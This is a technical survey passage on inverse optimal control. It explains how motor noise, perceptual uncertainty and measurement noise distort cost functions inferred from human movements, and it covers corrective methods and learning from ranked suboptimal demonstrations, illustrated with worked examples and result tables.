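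Karg, Stoll and colleagues (2022) show in *Inverse Stochastic Optimal Control for Linear-Quadratic Gaussian and Linear-Quadratic Sensorimotor Control Models* that when the dynamics are linear, the cost is quadratic and the noise is constant, the average movement depends only on the cost. With signal-dependent noise, it also depends on the noise. They point out that constant noise can shift the average too if the dynamics are nonlinear. The same can happen if the cost isn't quadratic, as with the cup.

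Fischer and colleagues found that a deterministic model could predict the average movement of mouse users "given a slightly modified cost function". So a good match to average movements doesn't show that it is safe to leave noise out of the model, because part of the fitted cost may be compensating for the missing noise.

### Why adding noise to the maximum entropy model can backfire

One possible fix is to weight each trajectory by its probability under the random dynamics times $e^{-C}$, but this treats good luck as if the person could choose it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that exact inference in such a model produces risk-seeking behaviour, and calls this an artefact of the model.

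Suppose a safe reach always costs 2, and a risky one costs 0 or 6 with equal probability. The risky reach costs 3 on average, so a sensible person prefers the safe one. The weights of the two options are

$$\text{safe: } e^{-2} \approx 0.135, \qquad \text{risky: } \tfrac{1}{2}e^{0} + \tfrac{1}{2}e^{-6} \approx 0.501$$

The model therefore predicts the risky reach 3.7 times as often as the safe one. If a person mostly chooses the safe reach, the model can fit those choices only by changing the cost, for example by adding a preference for whatever the safe reach has more of.

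The maximum causal entropy model, which Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey introduced in 2010, avoids this problem. It lets each action depend only on what has happened so far, and it averages future costs over the noise before taking the exponential. The safe reach is then 2.7 times as likely as the risky one. However, the model still derives all the randomness in the person's own actions from the cost, so execution noise that the experimenter hasn't included in the dynamics still distorts the weights.

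### Inferring what the person believed

Todorov's 2005 model of movement includes both signal-dependent noise and imperfect perception. The state changes according to

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + \xi_t + \sum_i \varepsilon_{i,t}\, C_i u_t$$

Here $\xi_t$ is constant noise, and each $\varepsilon_{i,t}$ is a random number that multiplies the command, so the last term grows with $u_t$. The person doesn't see $x_t$ exactly. They receive a noisy signal about it, keep an estimate $\hat x_t$ and act on that. The cost is quadratic, and the best command is $u_t = -L_t \hat x_t$, with

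$$L_t = \Big(R + B^\top P_{t+1} B + \sum_i C_i^\top (P_{t+1} + P^e_{t+1}) C_i\Big)^{-1} B^\top P_{t+1} A$$

The matrix $R$ holds the effort weights, $P$ measures how much the remaining cost depends on the state, and $P^e$ measures how much it depends on errors in the estimate. As in the button example, the noise term is added to the effort weights and makes the person act more gently. The noise term changes during the movement because $P$ and $P^e$ change, so a fixed effort weight can usually match it only roughly.

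*Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics* (Schultheis, Straub and Rothkopf, 2021) turned this model into an inverse method. The person's commands depend on where they think their hand is, but the experimenter can only record where it actually is. The method therefore tracks both the person's estimate of the state and the experimenter's probability distribution over that estimate.

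A one-dimensional version shows how this works. Let $x_t$ be the distance from the hand to the target. The person thinks it is $\hat x_t$ and tries to cover a fraction $L$ of that distance, with an error proportional to the size of the command:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - L\hat x_t(1 + c\,\varepsilon_t)$$

If the experimenter's belief about $\hat x_t$ has mean $\mu$ and variance $v$, the next distance has

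$$\text{mean } x_t - L\mu, \qquad \text{variance } L^2 v + c^2L^2(\mu^2 + v)$$

The distribution isn't exactly Gaussian, because it involves the product of two random quantities, the noise and the estimate. Schultheis and colleagues replace it with the Gaussian that has the same mean and variance, a step known as moment matching, and use that Gaussian to compute the likelihood of the recorded position. The recording also updates the experimenter's belief about the person's estimate. If the hand moved further than expected, the person probably thought the target was further away. The method repeats this calculation at each time step and multiplies the likelihoods to get the likelihood of the whole movement.

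Suppose $L = 0.2$, $c = 0.3$ and $v = 1$. The next position has a standard deviation of 0.64 centimetres when the person thinks the target is about 10 centimetres away, and 0.22 centimetres when they think it is about 1 centimetre away. A half-centimetre deviation is therefore unremarkable early in the reach but surprising near the end, when the commands are small. A model with constant noise would assign both deviations the same probability, and an analyst using it could mistake the early one for indifference to accuracy.

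Each new set of trial weights requires solving the person's control problem again. Todorov's solution alternates between improving the controller and improving the estimator, because each depends on the other when noise is signal-dependent. Schultheis and colleagues therefore search for the weights with an optimiser that doesn't need gradients. Because the dynamics are linear and the cost is quadratic, the method can't represent obstacles or competing routes.

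### Tests on simulated and real reaches

Schultheis and colleagues first tested the method on simulated single-joint reaches. The cost function had three unknown weights, on effort, final hand velocity and final hand acceleration. They used 100 reaches for each fit and repeated each fit ten times, over a range of true weights. The table gives the root mean squared error in the logarithms of the weights.

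| Noise assumed during inference | Error |
|---|---|
| Signal-dependent noise | 0.027 |
| No signal-dependent noise | 1.766 |
| Constant noise at the true average level | 0.702 |

If the logarithms are natural, a typical estimate was wrong by about 3 percent with the full method, by a factor of 5.8 without signal-dependent noise, and by a factor of 2 with constant noise. The constant-noise model had the advantage of being given the average noise level, which an experimenter with real data wouldn't normally know. Accurate estimates evidently also require modeling that larger commands are noisier and that the person takes this into account.

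Since the simulated person followed exactly the model the method assumes, these numbers show how much leaving out signal-dependent noise worsens the results if people do plan for it, but not whether they do. The method also did well on 2,000 randomly generated control problems and on simulated eye movements, apart from a few outliers. In another test, given only noisy positions from 20 reaches, it still recovered the simulated person's estimates of position, velocity and acceleration quite accurately.

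Schultheis and colleagues then used recordings of a rhesus monkey reaching from the centre of a workspace to surrounding targets, where it had to hold its hand to get a reward. The recordings contained only positions, so the method inferred velocity and acceleration. Reaches simulated with the fitted weights looked much like the real ones. But the monkey's true weights are unknown, so the resemblance shows only that the model can reproduce the data.

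The experimenter also had to supply the dynamics and the noise levels. Schultheis and colleagues argue that movement scientists often have quite accurate models of both and understand the cost least. Small errors in the noise level can still distort the inferred cost. In the button example with $k = 0.5$ and an effort weight of zero, an experimenter who set $k$ to 0.4 would infer from the average reach that the effort weight was 9 percent of the accuracy weight.

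### Fitting the noise together with the cost

The likelihood can in principle be used to estimate noise levels too, and Karg and colleagues designed their 2022 method to do so. Their algorithm alternates between two bilevel searches, one for the cost and one for the noise, to find values that together reproduce the average movement and its variance over time. The algorithm took nearly a day to run on an ordinary computer. *Bi-Level-Based Inverse Stochastic Optimal Control* (Karg, Hess and colleagues, 2023) replaced it with one that was about 33 times faster in a simulated example, and proved that the new algorithm converges to the best fit.

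The experimenter must still know the dynamics, the features in the cost and the form of the noise, such as which commands it multiplies. Only the sizes of the cost and noise terms are unknown. The guarantee also applies only to the fit, so if two combinations of cost and noise produce the same averages and variances, the best fit could be either of them.

### Perceptual uncertainty mistaken for a preference

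In *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems disentangles perceptual uncertainty*, Straub, Koeppl and colleagues (2023) extended the method of Schultheis and colleagues to nonlinear dynamics, such as those of arms, and to the common case of people moving in order to see better. Their likelihood includes sensory noise, motor noise and random variation in the intended action, so it can attribute scatter to all three. The experimenter doesn't need to record the motor commands, which in people are muscle or nerve signals.

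Straub and colleagues keep the computation manageable by linearising the dynamics around the recorded movement. They compute the person's control rule once around that movement, instead of planning a new movement for every candidate set of parameters. This is fast, taking about 140 seconds per fit for a reaching task, but it brings back Levine and Koltun's assumption that the demonstration lies near a local optimum. Straub and colleagues focus on tasks that a local planner can solve, and they expect inaccurate results when a person's belief has several separate peaks, for instance when the person isn't sure which of two doors is open.

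Straub and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks, with 100 sets of parameters per task and 50 movements per set. The unknowns were two cost weights and two noise levels. The baseline used the maximum causal entropy model with the same linearisation but without a model of what the person could see. It requires the commands as input, so they gave it estimates. The table shows the median relative error.

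| Task | Straub and colleagues | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching with a two-joint arm | 0.11 | 0.93 |
| Walking to a target | 0.31 | 1.99 |
| Swinging up a pendulum | 0.12 | 2.21 |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 0.41 | 3.82 |

These figures combine errors in the estimated costs with errors in the estimated noise levels, and in the reaching task the simpler baseline model estimated the noise particularly badly. The figures therefore overstate the model's error for an experimenter who wants only the costs.

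A separate test shows more directly how the cost goes wrong. A simulated agent has to reach a target in a room with a light on one side. Its estimate of its own position has an error whose standard deviation is 0.2 times its horizontal distance from the light. The agent has no preference for the light itself, but it first walks there, away from the target, to find out where it is, and then goes to the target.

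Both methods inferred the target's location. Straub and colleagues' method also correctly attributed the detour to poor vision and put almost no weight on being near the light. The baseline could not represent poor vision, so it attributed the detour to a preference for that side of the room. A planner using the baseline's cost would make the detour even if the whole room were lit.

### Expectations that look like costs

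An observer can also mistake a person's expectations for preferences. Someone who throws a bean bag short of its target may want to avoid overshooting, or may think the target is closer than it is. *Inverse Decision-Making Using Neural Amortized Bayesian Actors* (Straub, Niehues et al., 2024) studies single actions of this kind, such as a throw or a push.

Computing the best throw for every combination of expectations, noise and costs would take too long during fitting. A neural network is therefore trained once to produce the best action for any combination, a strategy called amortisation. Training took 10 minutes. Drawing 20,000 samples from the probability distribution over a person's parameters, based on 60 throws, then took about 10 seconds. A distribution is more useful here than a single best estimate because it shows when two explanations fit equally well.

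For throws that fall short, when Straub and colleagues estimated both the person's expectation and how much they disliked overshooting, the two estimates were strongly correlated, so a change in one could make up for a change in the other. Fixing either at its true value improved the estimate of the other.

They also found that the experimenter can distinguish a person's expectation from a dislike of effort by varying how clearly the person sees the target. In their simulation, the expectation has a spread of 0.2 on a logarithmic scale. It contributes 20 percent of the person's estimate when vision has an error of 0.1, and 50 percent when the error is 0.2, but a dislike of effort shortens the throw by nearly the same proportion in both cases. The fit estimated both the expectation and the effort cost well with 45 trials at each level, and less well with 90 trials at either level alone.

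Real data gave mixed results. For one person who threw bean bags at targets between 0.9 and 3.4 metres away, the inferred expectation was close to the actual average distance, and the best fit, by a small margin, came from a cost that treats overshooting and undershooting differently. For one person sliding a simulated puck, the data couldn't distinguish between the seven candidate costs. For one person producing forces of a given size, the inferred expectation depended heavily on which cost the researchers assumed. Most experiments weren't designed to separate expectations from costs, so this ambiguity is probably common.

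Later work covers other limitations. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method by Hoiles and colleagues (2020) for modelling people who find gathering information costly. It infers both their preferences and their attention costs, but from choices instead of continuous movements. *Consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time nonlinear stochastic systems* and *Consistent inverse optimal control for infinite time-horizon discounted nonlinear systems* (2026) aim for estimates that approach the true cost as data accumulate. The latter deals with noisy recordings, which bias methods that minimise violations of the KKT conditions.

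### When noise and cost can be separated

Scatter in a single task isn't enough to distinguish motor noise from preference. True weights of 4 and 1 with a noise variance of 0.25 in both directions would produce variances of 0.5 and 1.25, but so would weights of 2 and 0.8 with no noise. Weights of 2 and 4, which reverse the person's priorities, would also produce them if there were a noise variance of 1 in the near-far direction only.

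An experimenter can measure the noise separately, for example by asking the person to hold forces of different sizes and recording how much the forces fluctuate. Subtracting the measured noise covariance $S$ from the covariance $\Sigma$ of the recorded endpoints gives $W = (\Sigma - S)^{-1}$. If the measured noise variance is 0.30 instead of the true 0.25, the estimated weights are 5 and 1.05. Their ratio is 4.75, which is closer to the true 4 than the uncorrected 2.5. But if noise accounts for nearly all the scatter, subtraction hardly helps. With a true weight of 100, the recorded variance is 0.26, so measuring the noise as 0.24 would give a weight of 50, and measuring it as 0.26 would give an infinite weight.

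The experimenter can also change the stakes. Suppose doubling the payment for accuracy doubles both weights. The intended variance then halves while the execution noise stays the same, so the left-right variance falls from 0.5 to 0.375. This drop of 0.125 is half the original intended variance, so the intended variance was 0.25 and the other 0.25 was noise. Measuring such a small drop takes a lot of data. Its standard error is about 0.09 with 100 reaches at each payment and about 0.03 with 1,000. The calculation also fails if people respond to the higher payment with smaller, slower commands, because signal-dependent noise then falls too.

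Corrections during a movement provide further evidence. Suppose a person tries to keep their hand on a line. At each step they correct a fraction $L$ of the current deviation, and noise adds a new error with variance $s^2$. The deviations then have variance $s^2/(1 - (1-L)^2)$, and the correlation between one deviation and the next is $1 - L$. A person with $L = 0.5$ and $s^2 = 0.75$ and another with $L = 0.1$ and $s^2 = 0.19$ both have a variance of 1, but their correlations are 0.5 and 0.9. The correlation therefore distinguishes the person who corrects strongly and has more noise from the one who corrects weakly and has less.

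For this simple system, the weight on staying on the line divided by the weight on effort is $L^2/(1-L)$, or 0.5 for the first person and 0.011 for the second. Relative to effort, the first person cares 45 times as much about staying on the line, although the two hands stray equally far. A maximum entropy model of the whole movement can also use these correlations, but the scale of its weights still has to account for the size of the noise, so comparisons between a noisy direction and a steady one remain wrong.

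An experimenter can tell caution from preference by changing the motor noise, for example with a brace that steadies the hand. People should then pass closer to the cup if they were keeping away because their hands were unsteady, but the brace should make little difference if they dislike being near cups.

This test assumes that people know how noisy they are and plan for it, but they may not. The people in de Rugy and colleagues' wrist experiment didn't use a muscle any less when it became noisy. If we assumed they were planning for the noise, we would conclude that they cared little about accuracy. We could instead let the noise a person plans for differ from the noise in their arm. But in the button example, the average reach depends on $w_1 + k^2 w_2$, where $k$ is now the noise the person expects. We can no longer estimate that $k$ from the scatter, so a dislike of effort and an exaggerated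 fear of missing would again predict the same reaches.

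## Noise in methods that test optimality conditions

Noise can distort the inferred cost even when the demonstrator never reacts to it, as with camera errors. Optimality-condition methods, which pick the weights that bring the slope of the cost closest to zero, are particularly sensitive to noise. They compute the slope at the recorded movement rather than at the movement the person made or intended, and the resulting errors don't cancel out over many recordings.

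### Why least squares gives the wrong weights

Suppose a person reaches towards a target at 1 but minds effort, so an action $u$ costs

$$C(u) = \frac{\theta}{2}(u-1)^2 + \frac{w}{2}u^2$$

Both true weights are 1, so the best action is 0.5. The recordings scatter around 0.5 with a variance of 0.05. An optimality-condition method computes the slope $\theta(u_i - 1) + w u_i$ for each recording $u_i$ and minimises the sum of the squares. It has to hold something fixed to rule out the all-zero weights. If we fix the effort weight $w$ at 1, the estimate is

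$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_i u_i(1-u_i)}{\sum_i (1-u_i)^2} \;\to\; \frac{0.5 - 0.3}{0.3} \approx 0.67$$

Without noise, the numerator and denominator would both average 0.25, so the estimate would be 1. Noise raises the average of $u^2$ from 0.25 to 0.30, which makes the numerator smaller and the denominator larger. The result depends on what we hold fixed.

| Held fixed | Target weight | Effort weight | Ratio |
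|---|---|---|---|
| Effort weight at 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Target weight at 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 1.5 |
| Sum of the weights at 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The same recordings can therefore make the person seem to care either more or less about effort than about the target. More recordings don't help. With the effort weight fixed, the standard error of the estimate falls from about 0.06 after 100 recordings to about 0.006 after 10,000, but the estimate stays close to 0.67.

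Rickenbach and colleagues write the optimality conditions as a regression, $J(U)\beta = 0$, where the matrix $J(U)$ contains the gradients of the features and constraints at the action sequence $U$, and $\beta$ contains the weights and multipliers. The quantity to predict is always exactly zero, so all the noise is in the predictors. Statisticians call this an errors-in-variables problem. In ordinary regression, noise in the predicted quantity averages out, while noise in the predictors biases the coefficients.

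For a quadratic cost with Hessian $H_w$ and recordings $u^* + n$, where the noise $n$ has mean zero and covariance $S$, the average squared slope is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla C_w(u^* + n) \rVert^2 = \lVert \nabla C_w(u^*) \rVert^2 + \mathrm{tr}(H_w S H_w)$$

The method should minimise only the first term, which is zero at the true weights. The second term penalises curvature, which biases the estimate towards weights that make the cost flatter. Both terms grow in proportion to the number of recordings, so adding recordings does not change their balance.

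In the example, the curvature is $\theta + w$, so fixing the sum of the weights fixes the curvature and gives the right ratio. For a longer movement, we would have to hold $\mathrm{tr}(H_w S H_w)$ fixed, which requires knowing the noise covariance at least up to a scale factor. Levine and Koltun's local likelihood doesn't have this bias in the example, because it divides the squared slope by the curvature and also has a term that increases with curvature. Maximizing it would give weights of 10 and 10, so the ratio is right and the noise affects only the scale.

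An estimator is consistent if it approaches the true value as the number of demonstrations grows. Least squares on the slopes is not consistent here, but averaging the recordings before computing the slope gives a consistent estimator, because the average $\bar u$ approaches 0.5 and the estimate $\bar u / (1 - \bar u)$ therefore approaches 1. However, averaging requires all the recordings to have the same starting point, timing and optimum.

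### How little noise it takes

Bečanović and colleagues (2024) credit Aswani, Shen and Siddiq's *Inverse Optimization with Noisy Data* (2018) with proving that minimising violations of the optimality conditions is inconsistent in general. For a practical demonstration, they cite *On the Reliability of Inverse Optimal Control* (2022), in which Colombel, Daney and Charpillet found that noise of only 0.1 degrees in the joint angles of a planar two-joint arm caused large errors in both the weights and the movements predicted from them.

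An error of a tenth of a degree matters because calculating accelerations magnifies small errors, as it does with marker positions. If we sample a 1.2-second reach every hundredth of a second, independent errors of 0.1 degrees in the angles become acceleration errors of about 2,400 degrees per second squared, while the peak acceleration of a smooth 60-degree reach of that duration is about 240. Filtering reduces the problem, but some rapid error usually remains. Features such as jerk curve most steeply in response to rapid errors, so the hidden penalty on curvature should reduce their weights the most. This could make a person who moves very smoothly appear not to care about smoothness.

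Bečanović and colleagues' single-level method avoids the bias because it imposes the optimality conditions on the predicted movement, not on the recording. The noise is then in the quantity to be matched instead of in the predictors. In the example with the target at 1, the predicted action is the average of the recordings, so the estimate again tends to 1.

They tested the method on a simulated two-joint reach lasting 1.2 seconds. The cost function combined joint velocity, joint torque, hand velocity, joint jerk and the rate of change of torque. They added noise to each joint angle at 11 levels, from 0.1 to 10 degrees. For each combination, they fitted a single noisy movement, starting from random weights. A fit took 0.549 seconds on average across the noise levels, compared with 8.240 seconds for the bilevel method.

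The error in the recovered movement grew in proportion to the noise. Only a few noise levels produced large errors in the weights, and in some of those cases the recovered movement still matched well. Bečanović and colleagues attribute this to features that favour similar movements, such as low joint velocity and low joint jerk. Shifting weight from one to the other hardly changes the optimal movement, so the fit can return a wrong combination because it matches the noise slightly better. They suggest using more than one demonstration.

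The number of demonstrations needed depends on how similar the features are. Suppose the best action would be 0.50 under one feature alone and 0.51 under another, and their weights add up to 1. Moving all the weight from one feature to the other changes the best action by only 0.01. With a noise variance of 0.05, we would need 50,000 demonstrations to estimate each weight with a standard error of 0.1. The estimator is consistent, but few laboratories could collect enough data to benefit from its consistency.

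Colombel and colleagues proposed a different fix in 2023. Weights can satisfy the conditions exactly only where the matrix of gradients loses rank, so their method first moves the noisy recording to the nearest trajectory where that happens, then calculates the weights from that trajectory. According to Bečanović and colleagues, the rank condition is slow to compute, and Colombel and colleagues had to represent movements as low-degree polynomials to keep the search small.

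### Estimating the clean movement together with the weights

Rickenbach and colleagues also estimate a clean movement, but use several demonstrations and allow for constraints. They assume that each recorded action sequence is the same optimal sequence $U$ plus noise. If nothing is known about the noise distribution, they solve

$$\min_{U, \beta} \sum_d (U - U_d)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (U - U_d) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J(U)\beta = 0$$

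together with the conditions on the constraints and their multipliers. Here $U_d$ is the recording of demonstration $d$, and $\Sigma$ is the noise covariance. Since $\Sigma$ is unknown, the method alternates between estimating it from the differences between $U$ and the recordings and solving for $U$ and $\beta$ again.

If the noise has a known distribution, such as a Gaussian, a Bayesian version of the method starts from prior distributions over the movement, the weights and the noise covariance. It draws random samples to estimate the covariance and find a good starting point, then searches for the most probable movement and weights. It penalises violations of $J(U)\beta = 0$ instead of forbidding them.

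Requiring the clean movement to be optimal for some set of weights can remove more noise than averaging does. For a simulated spring and damper with noise at 20 percent of the average input, the error in the estimated actions was 0.04, compared with 0.11 for the average of the recordings. The table shows the root mean squared error in the weights at the same noise level.

| Simulated system | Least squares on the conditions | Joint estimation |
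|---|---|---|
| Spring and damper | 2.89 | 1.05 |
| Bicycle | 3.18 | 0.98 |
| Insulin and blood glucose | 0.24 | 0.12 |

For the bicycle, joint estimation was no better than averaging at recovering the actions, but it estimated the weights much more accurately than least squares did. The least-squares error for the bicycle was also about 3.2 at a quarter of this noise level. Errors-in-variables bias should grow with the noise, so part of that error probably has another cause.

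Rickenbach and colleagues prove that both versions are consistent when the dynamics are linear, the features are quadratic, the constraints are linear inequalities and the solver finds the global minimum of the estimation problem. The version for unknown distributions also requires the noise to have mean zero. The proofs show that the estimated movement approaches the optimal one. The weights follow only if the optimal movement determines them up to scale, which it wouldn't if two features were interchangeable.

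### Constraints that noise switches off

Noise causes a separate problem when a movement reaches a limit, such as a maximum torque, because the KKT conditions allow a nonzero slope only at such a limit.

Suppose that in the example with the target at 1, the action can't exceed 0.4. The person would prefer 0.5, so they stop at 0.4. If the recorded action is 0.39, the method infers a target weight of $0.39/0.61 \approx 0.64$ instead of 1, which makes the person appear to care less about the target than they do. A recorded action of 0.41 gives 0.69. Both estimates are too low because the standard conditions account for the limit only when the recorded action is exactly on it. With continuous noise, that has probability zero, so the method treats every task as if it had no limits.

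One simple fix is to treat recordings beyond the limit as if they were exactly on it. That helps with the reading of 0.41 but not with the reading of 0.39. Rickenbach, Lahr and Zeilinger (2025), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation*, handle both. They replace the limit with a penalty on exceeding it, $\rho \max(0, u - 0.4)$, which leads to the same optimal movement if $\rho$ is large enough. They then average this penalty over the noise, which smooths out the kink at the limit. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, its slope becomes

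$$\rho\, F\!\left(\frac{u - 0.4}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $F$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and $u$ is the average of the recordings at that moment. If $\sigma$ is 0.05, the slope at 0.39 is $0.42\rho$, so the fit can attribute some of the person's restraint to the limit. The method sets the penalty to zero wherever it is very small, since otherwise every limit would add an unknown at every moment.

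They tested the method with ten demonstrations per fit. The table shows the root mean squared error in the weights with noise at 10 percent of the average input.

| Simulated system | Standard conditions | Treating violations as on the limit | Smoothed penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring and damper | 4.12 | 1.08 | 1.34 |
| Pendulum | 8.60 | 8.59 | 1.70 |
| Bicycle | 434.81 | 66.70 | 0.64 |

The smoothed penalty was also robust when the assumed bicycle length was wrong by up to 5 percent, with an error of 0.94 at the same noise level.

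Smoothing may not account for all of the improvement. The new method also adds up the slopes across demonstrations before squaring, whereas the standard method squares each demonstration's slopes first. In the example without a limit, adding first is equivalent to averaging the recordings, which removes the errors-in-variables bias. A fairer comparison would add before squaring in all three methods.

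The only guarantee is that the penalty gives the same weights as the standard conditions when the demonstrations have no noise. The noisy version requires linear constraints and Gaussian noise of known size. The paper acknowledges that its least-squares estimate is generally biased, but defends least squares as accurate enough when the noise is sufficiently small. Bečanović and colleagues disagree and say researchers in the field now accept that nobody should use the standard method in its current form. For human joint angles, the results at 0.1 degrees support their view.

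### Consistent estimators for nonlinear systems

Two recent methods come with consistency results for nonlinear dynamics. They use certificates of global optimality instead of first-order conditions. For discrete time steps and random dynamics, the waste of taking action $u$ in state $x$ is

$$\psi(x,u) = \ell(x,u) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(x')] - V(x)$$

Here $\ell$ is the cost of the current step, $V$ is the cost still to come, $x'$ is the next state, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor below 1 that gives later costs less weight. Both methods, like Rouot and Lasserre's, require waste to be nonnegative and minimise its average over the demonstrations. To exclude solutions that make every movement optimal, they require the total waste over all possible states and actions to be at least 1.

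*Consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time nonlinear stochastic systems* (November 2025) allows random disturbances to the movement but assumes that the recordings are exact. If a gust of wind pushes the hand, the person sees its new position and chooses the best action from there. Each recorded action is therefore optimal for its recorded state, and the gust adds no error to the predictors.

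The guarantee requires known dynamics whose random outcomes change smoothly with the state and action, known features, and states and actions that lie within fixed ranges. The starting states must cover the whole range, and the person must follow a single optimal rule that assigns one action to each state. The average waste under the estimated cost then approaches zero as the number of demonstrations increases and polynomials of increasing degree approximate $V$ and the waste.

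The observed behaviour becomes nearly optimal for the estimated cost. The estimated weights approach the true ones only if no weights other than multiples of the true ones explain the behaviour equally well. The paper gives the example of a person who always chooses an action of zero, which is optimal for a cost of either $u^2$ or $u^4$.

In a test on a pendulum, the error in the weights fell to about 5 percent with around 100 one-step recordings, and more recordings didn't reduce it further. Higher-degree polynomials reduced it to about 2 percent. Extra data alone can't remove the error that comes from approximating $V$ and the waste. The pendulum's motion was deterministic, which violates the smoothness condition, so the method can work outside the conditions of its proof.

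*Consistent inverse optimal control for infinite time-horizon discounted nonlinear systems*, from February 2026, adds measurement noise in both states and actions. It relies on the fact that the average of a polynomial depends only on the moments of the data, such as the averages of $u$, $u^2$ and $u^3$. If we know the noise distribution, we can work out its effect on each moment and correct for it.

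The same correction fixes the estimate in the original least-squares example. The recorded average of $u^2$ is 0.30, and subtracting the noise variance of 0.05 gives 0.25, so the estimate becomes $(0.5 - 0.25)/0.25 = 1$. If we wrongly took the noise variance to be 0.04, the estimate would be 0.92, still much better than the uncorrected 0.67.

The method also uses the known dynamics, which link the moments at one time step to those at the next. It combines both sources of information in a weighted least-squares fit and estimates the cost from the resulting moments. It requires known dynamics, known features, and a noise distribution that doesn't change over time or depend on the movement. The paper suggests obtaining this distribution by calibrating the sensors. The recordings must also be long enough to include every state the person would visit with non-negligible probability. Unlike the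 2025 method, this one covers deterministic dynamics.

As recordings accumulate, the estimated moments approach a limit whose distance from the true moments is at most proportional to the polynomial approximation error, so consistency again requires the polynomial degree to increase with the amount of data. However, high-degree moments need a lot of data because a few extreme recordings dominate them. For normally distributed recordings centred on zero, the relative standard error of an average over 1,000 recordings is 4.5 percent for squares and 86 percent for tenth powers.

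### Assuming that every recording has the same optimum

The consistency results of Rickenbach and colleagues hold only at the global optimum of the estimation problem. Their method multiplies unknown weights by an unknown movement, so the problem isn't convex even for a linear system, and a solver can get stuck in one of its local optima. With nonlinear dynamics, they can guarantee only that the solver reaches a local optimum, and their blood-glucose test needed very careful solver tuning. The 2025 paper on stochastic systems describes this limitation as typical of estimators that minimise an average over the data. That paper and the 2026 paper both avoid it by keeping the estimation convex.

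Convexity helps the researcher find the best estimate, but it doesn't help if the demonstrator has settled in a worse basin. The earlier result for the double well still holds with noise. The cost there is $(u^2 - 1)^2 + \theta u$, the true $\theta$ is 0.2, and the demonstrator always aims for the shallower minimum at 0.974. With enough recordings, joint estimation returns 0.2, while a method that assumes global optimality returns a value near zero. The global method can't treat the choice of well as noise, because the demonstrator misses the global optimum at $-1.024$ by about 2 in the same direction every time, and the noise models here don't include a constant error.

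Joint estimation fails if the demonstrator uses both wells. With half of the recordings around $-1.024$ and half around 0.974, the clean movement closest to all of them is their average, $-0.025$. The first-order conditions hold there for $\theta \approx -0.1$, which has the wrong sign, and the supposedly optimal movement is on top of the ridge. More recordings make this estimate more precise but don't move it towards 0.2.

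## Learning from demonstrations known to be suboptimal

The noise models in the last section treat recordings as scattered around an optimum, but sometimes the researcher knows that this is wrong. A person steering a robot arm with a joystick for the first time will probably take a long, jerky path that isn't even locally optimal under any sensible cost. We can't tell from the path alone whether this person has unusual preferences or ordinary preferences and little skill, so we need other information. Someone could rank the demonstrations, mark some as failures, or push the robot towards a better path. The researcher could also estimate how skilled each demonstrator is.

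### What a ranking rules out

Suppose a learner makes three drives between the same two places, and an instructor ranks them by length plus risk, each with a weight of 1.

| Drive | Length | Risk | True cost | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 14 | 3 | 17 | Best |
| E | 12 | 6 | 18 | Middle |
| F | 18 | 2 | 20 | Worst |

Another road, which the learner never found, has length 10 and risk 2. It is shorter and safer than D, so only all-zero weights make D optimal. The best non-negative weights under the maximum entropy model are also zero, because the three drives are longer and riskier on average (length 14.7, risk 3.7) than a random choice among all four routes (13.5 and 3.25). Zero weights would mean that the learner cared about neither length nor risk.

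The ranking gives a more useful answer. Each comparison is an inequality between two costs:

$$\text{D better than E: } 14w_L + 3w_R < 12w_L + 6w_R \;\Longrightarrow\; w_R > 0.67\,w_L$$

$$\text{E better than F: } 12w_L + 6w_R < 18w_L + 2w_R \;\Longrightarrow\; w_R < 1.5\,w_L$$

Comparing D with F gives $w_R < 4w_L$, which the other two comparisons already imply. The ranking therefore limits the ratio of risk weight to length weight to between 0.67 and 1.5, a range that includes the true ratio of 1. If the instructor had only said that D was the best of the three, ratios up to 4 would also have been possible.

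A ranking can also separate habit from preference, which recordings alone couldn't do for the habitual commuter and the driver who took route B to avoid a toll. If both drivers have tried both routes and rank them honestly, the commuter will put A first and the other driver will put B first. The commuter's ranking implies $w_R < 4w_L$, the reverse of the inequality derived by assuming the habit was optimal. However, a commuter who has never driven A may not be able to rank it.

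### Fitting a cost to ranked pairs

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, turned rankings into a method called Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation (T-REX). Written with costs, it assumes that the probability of ranking trajectory $i$ above trajectory $j$ is

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{-C(i)}}{e^{-C(i)} + e^{-C(j)}}$$

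and it minimises the sum of $-\log P(i \succ j)$ over all ranked pairs. This is the maximum entropy model with only two options, so there is no integral over all trajectories and no need to plan movements during fitting. A reinforcement learning algorithm then searches for behaviour with a low fitted cost.

In the driving example, if we fix the length weight at 1, the loss is lowest at a risk weight of 1.08. If both weights are free, the loss keeps falling as they grow, because larger weights make the same ranking more certain. As they grow, their ratio approaches 1.14. A penalty on large weights or a few contradictory rankings would keep the weights finite.

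T-REX usually replaces the weighted features with a neural network that assigns a cost to each state. A dozen trajectories give only 66 pairs, too few to train the network, so Brown and colleagues cut the trajectories into short pieces and gave each piece the rank of its whole trajectory. Some of these ranks are wrong, since a poor trajectory can contain a good stretch. *SPLASH!* (2025) points out that different sections of a long task may not be comparable.

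The main continuous tests used three simulated robots that had to run forward as fast as possible without falling. The demonstrations came from a reinforcement learning agent early in its training. Brown and colleagues ranked them by their true scores and gave T-REX only the worst ones. The table shows the distance travelled.

| Robot and demonstrations | Best demonstration | T-REX | T-REX, ranked by time | Agent trained on the true reward |
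|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, worst 9 | 12.5 | 46.9 | 51.4 | 199.1 |
| HalfCheetah, worst 12 | 45.0 | 61.6 | 54.9 | 199.1 |
| HalfCheetah, worst 24 | 89.9 | 143.4 | 154.7 | 199.1 |
| Hopper, worst 9 | 3.7 | 15.1 | 10.7 | 15.9 |
| Hopper, worst 12 | 5.4 | 10.1 | 11.4 | 15.9 |
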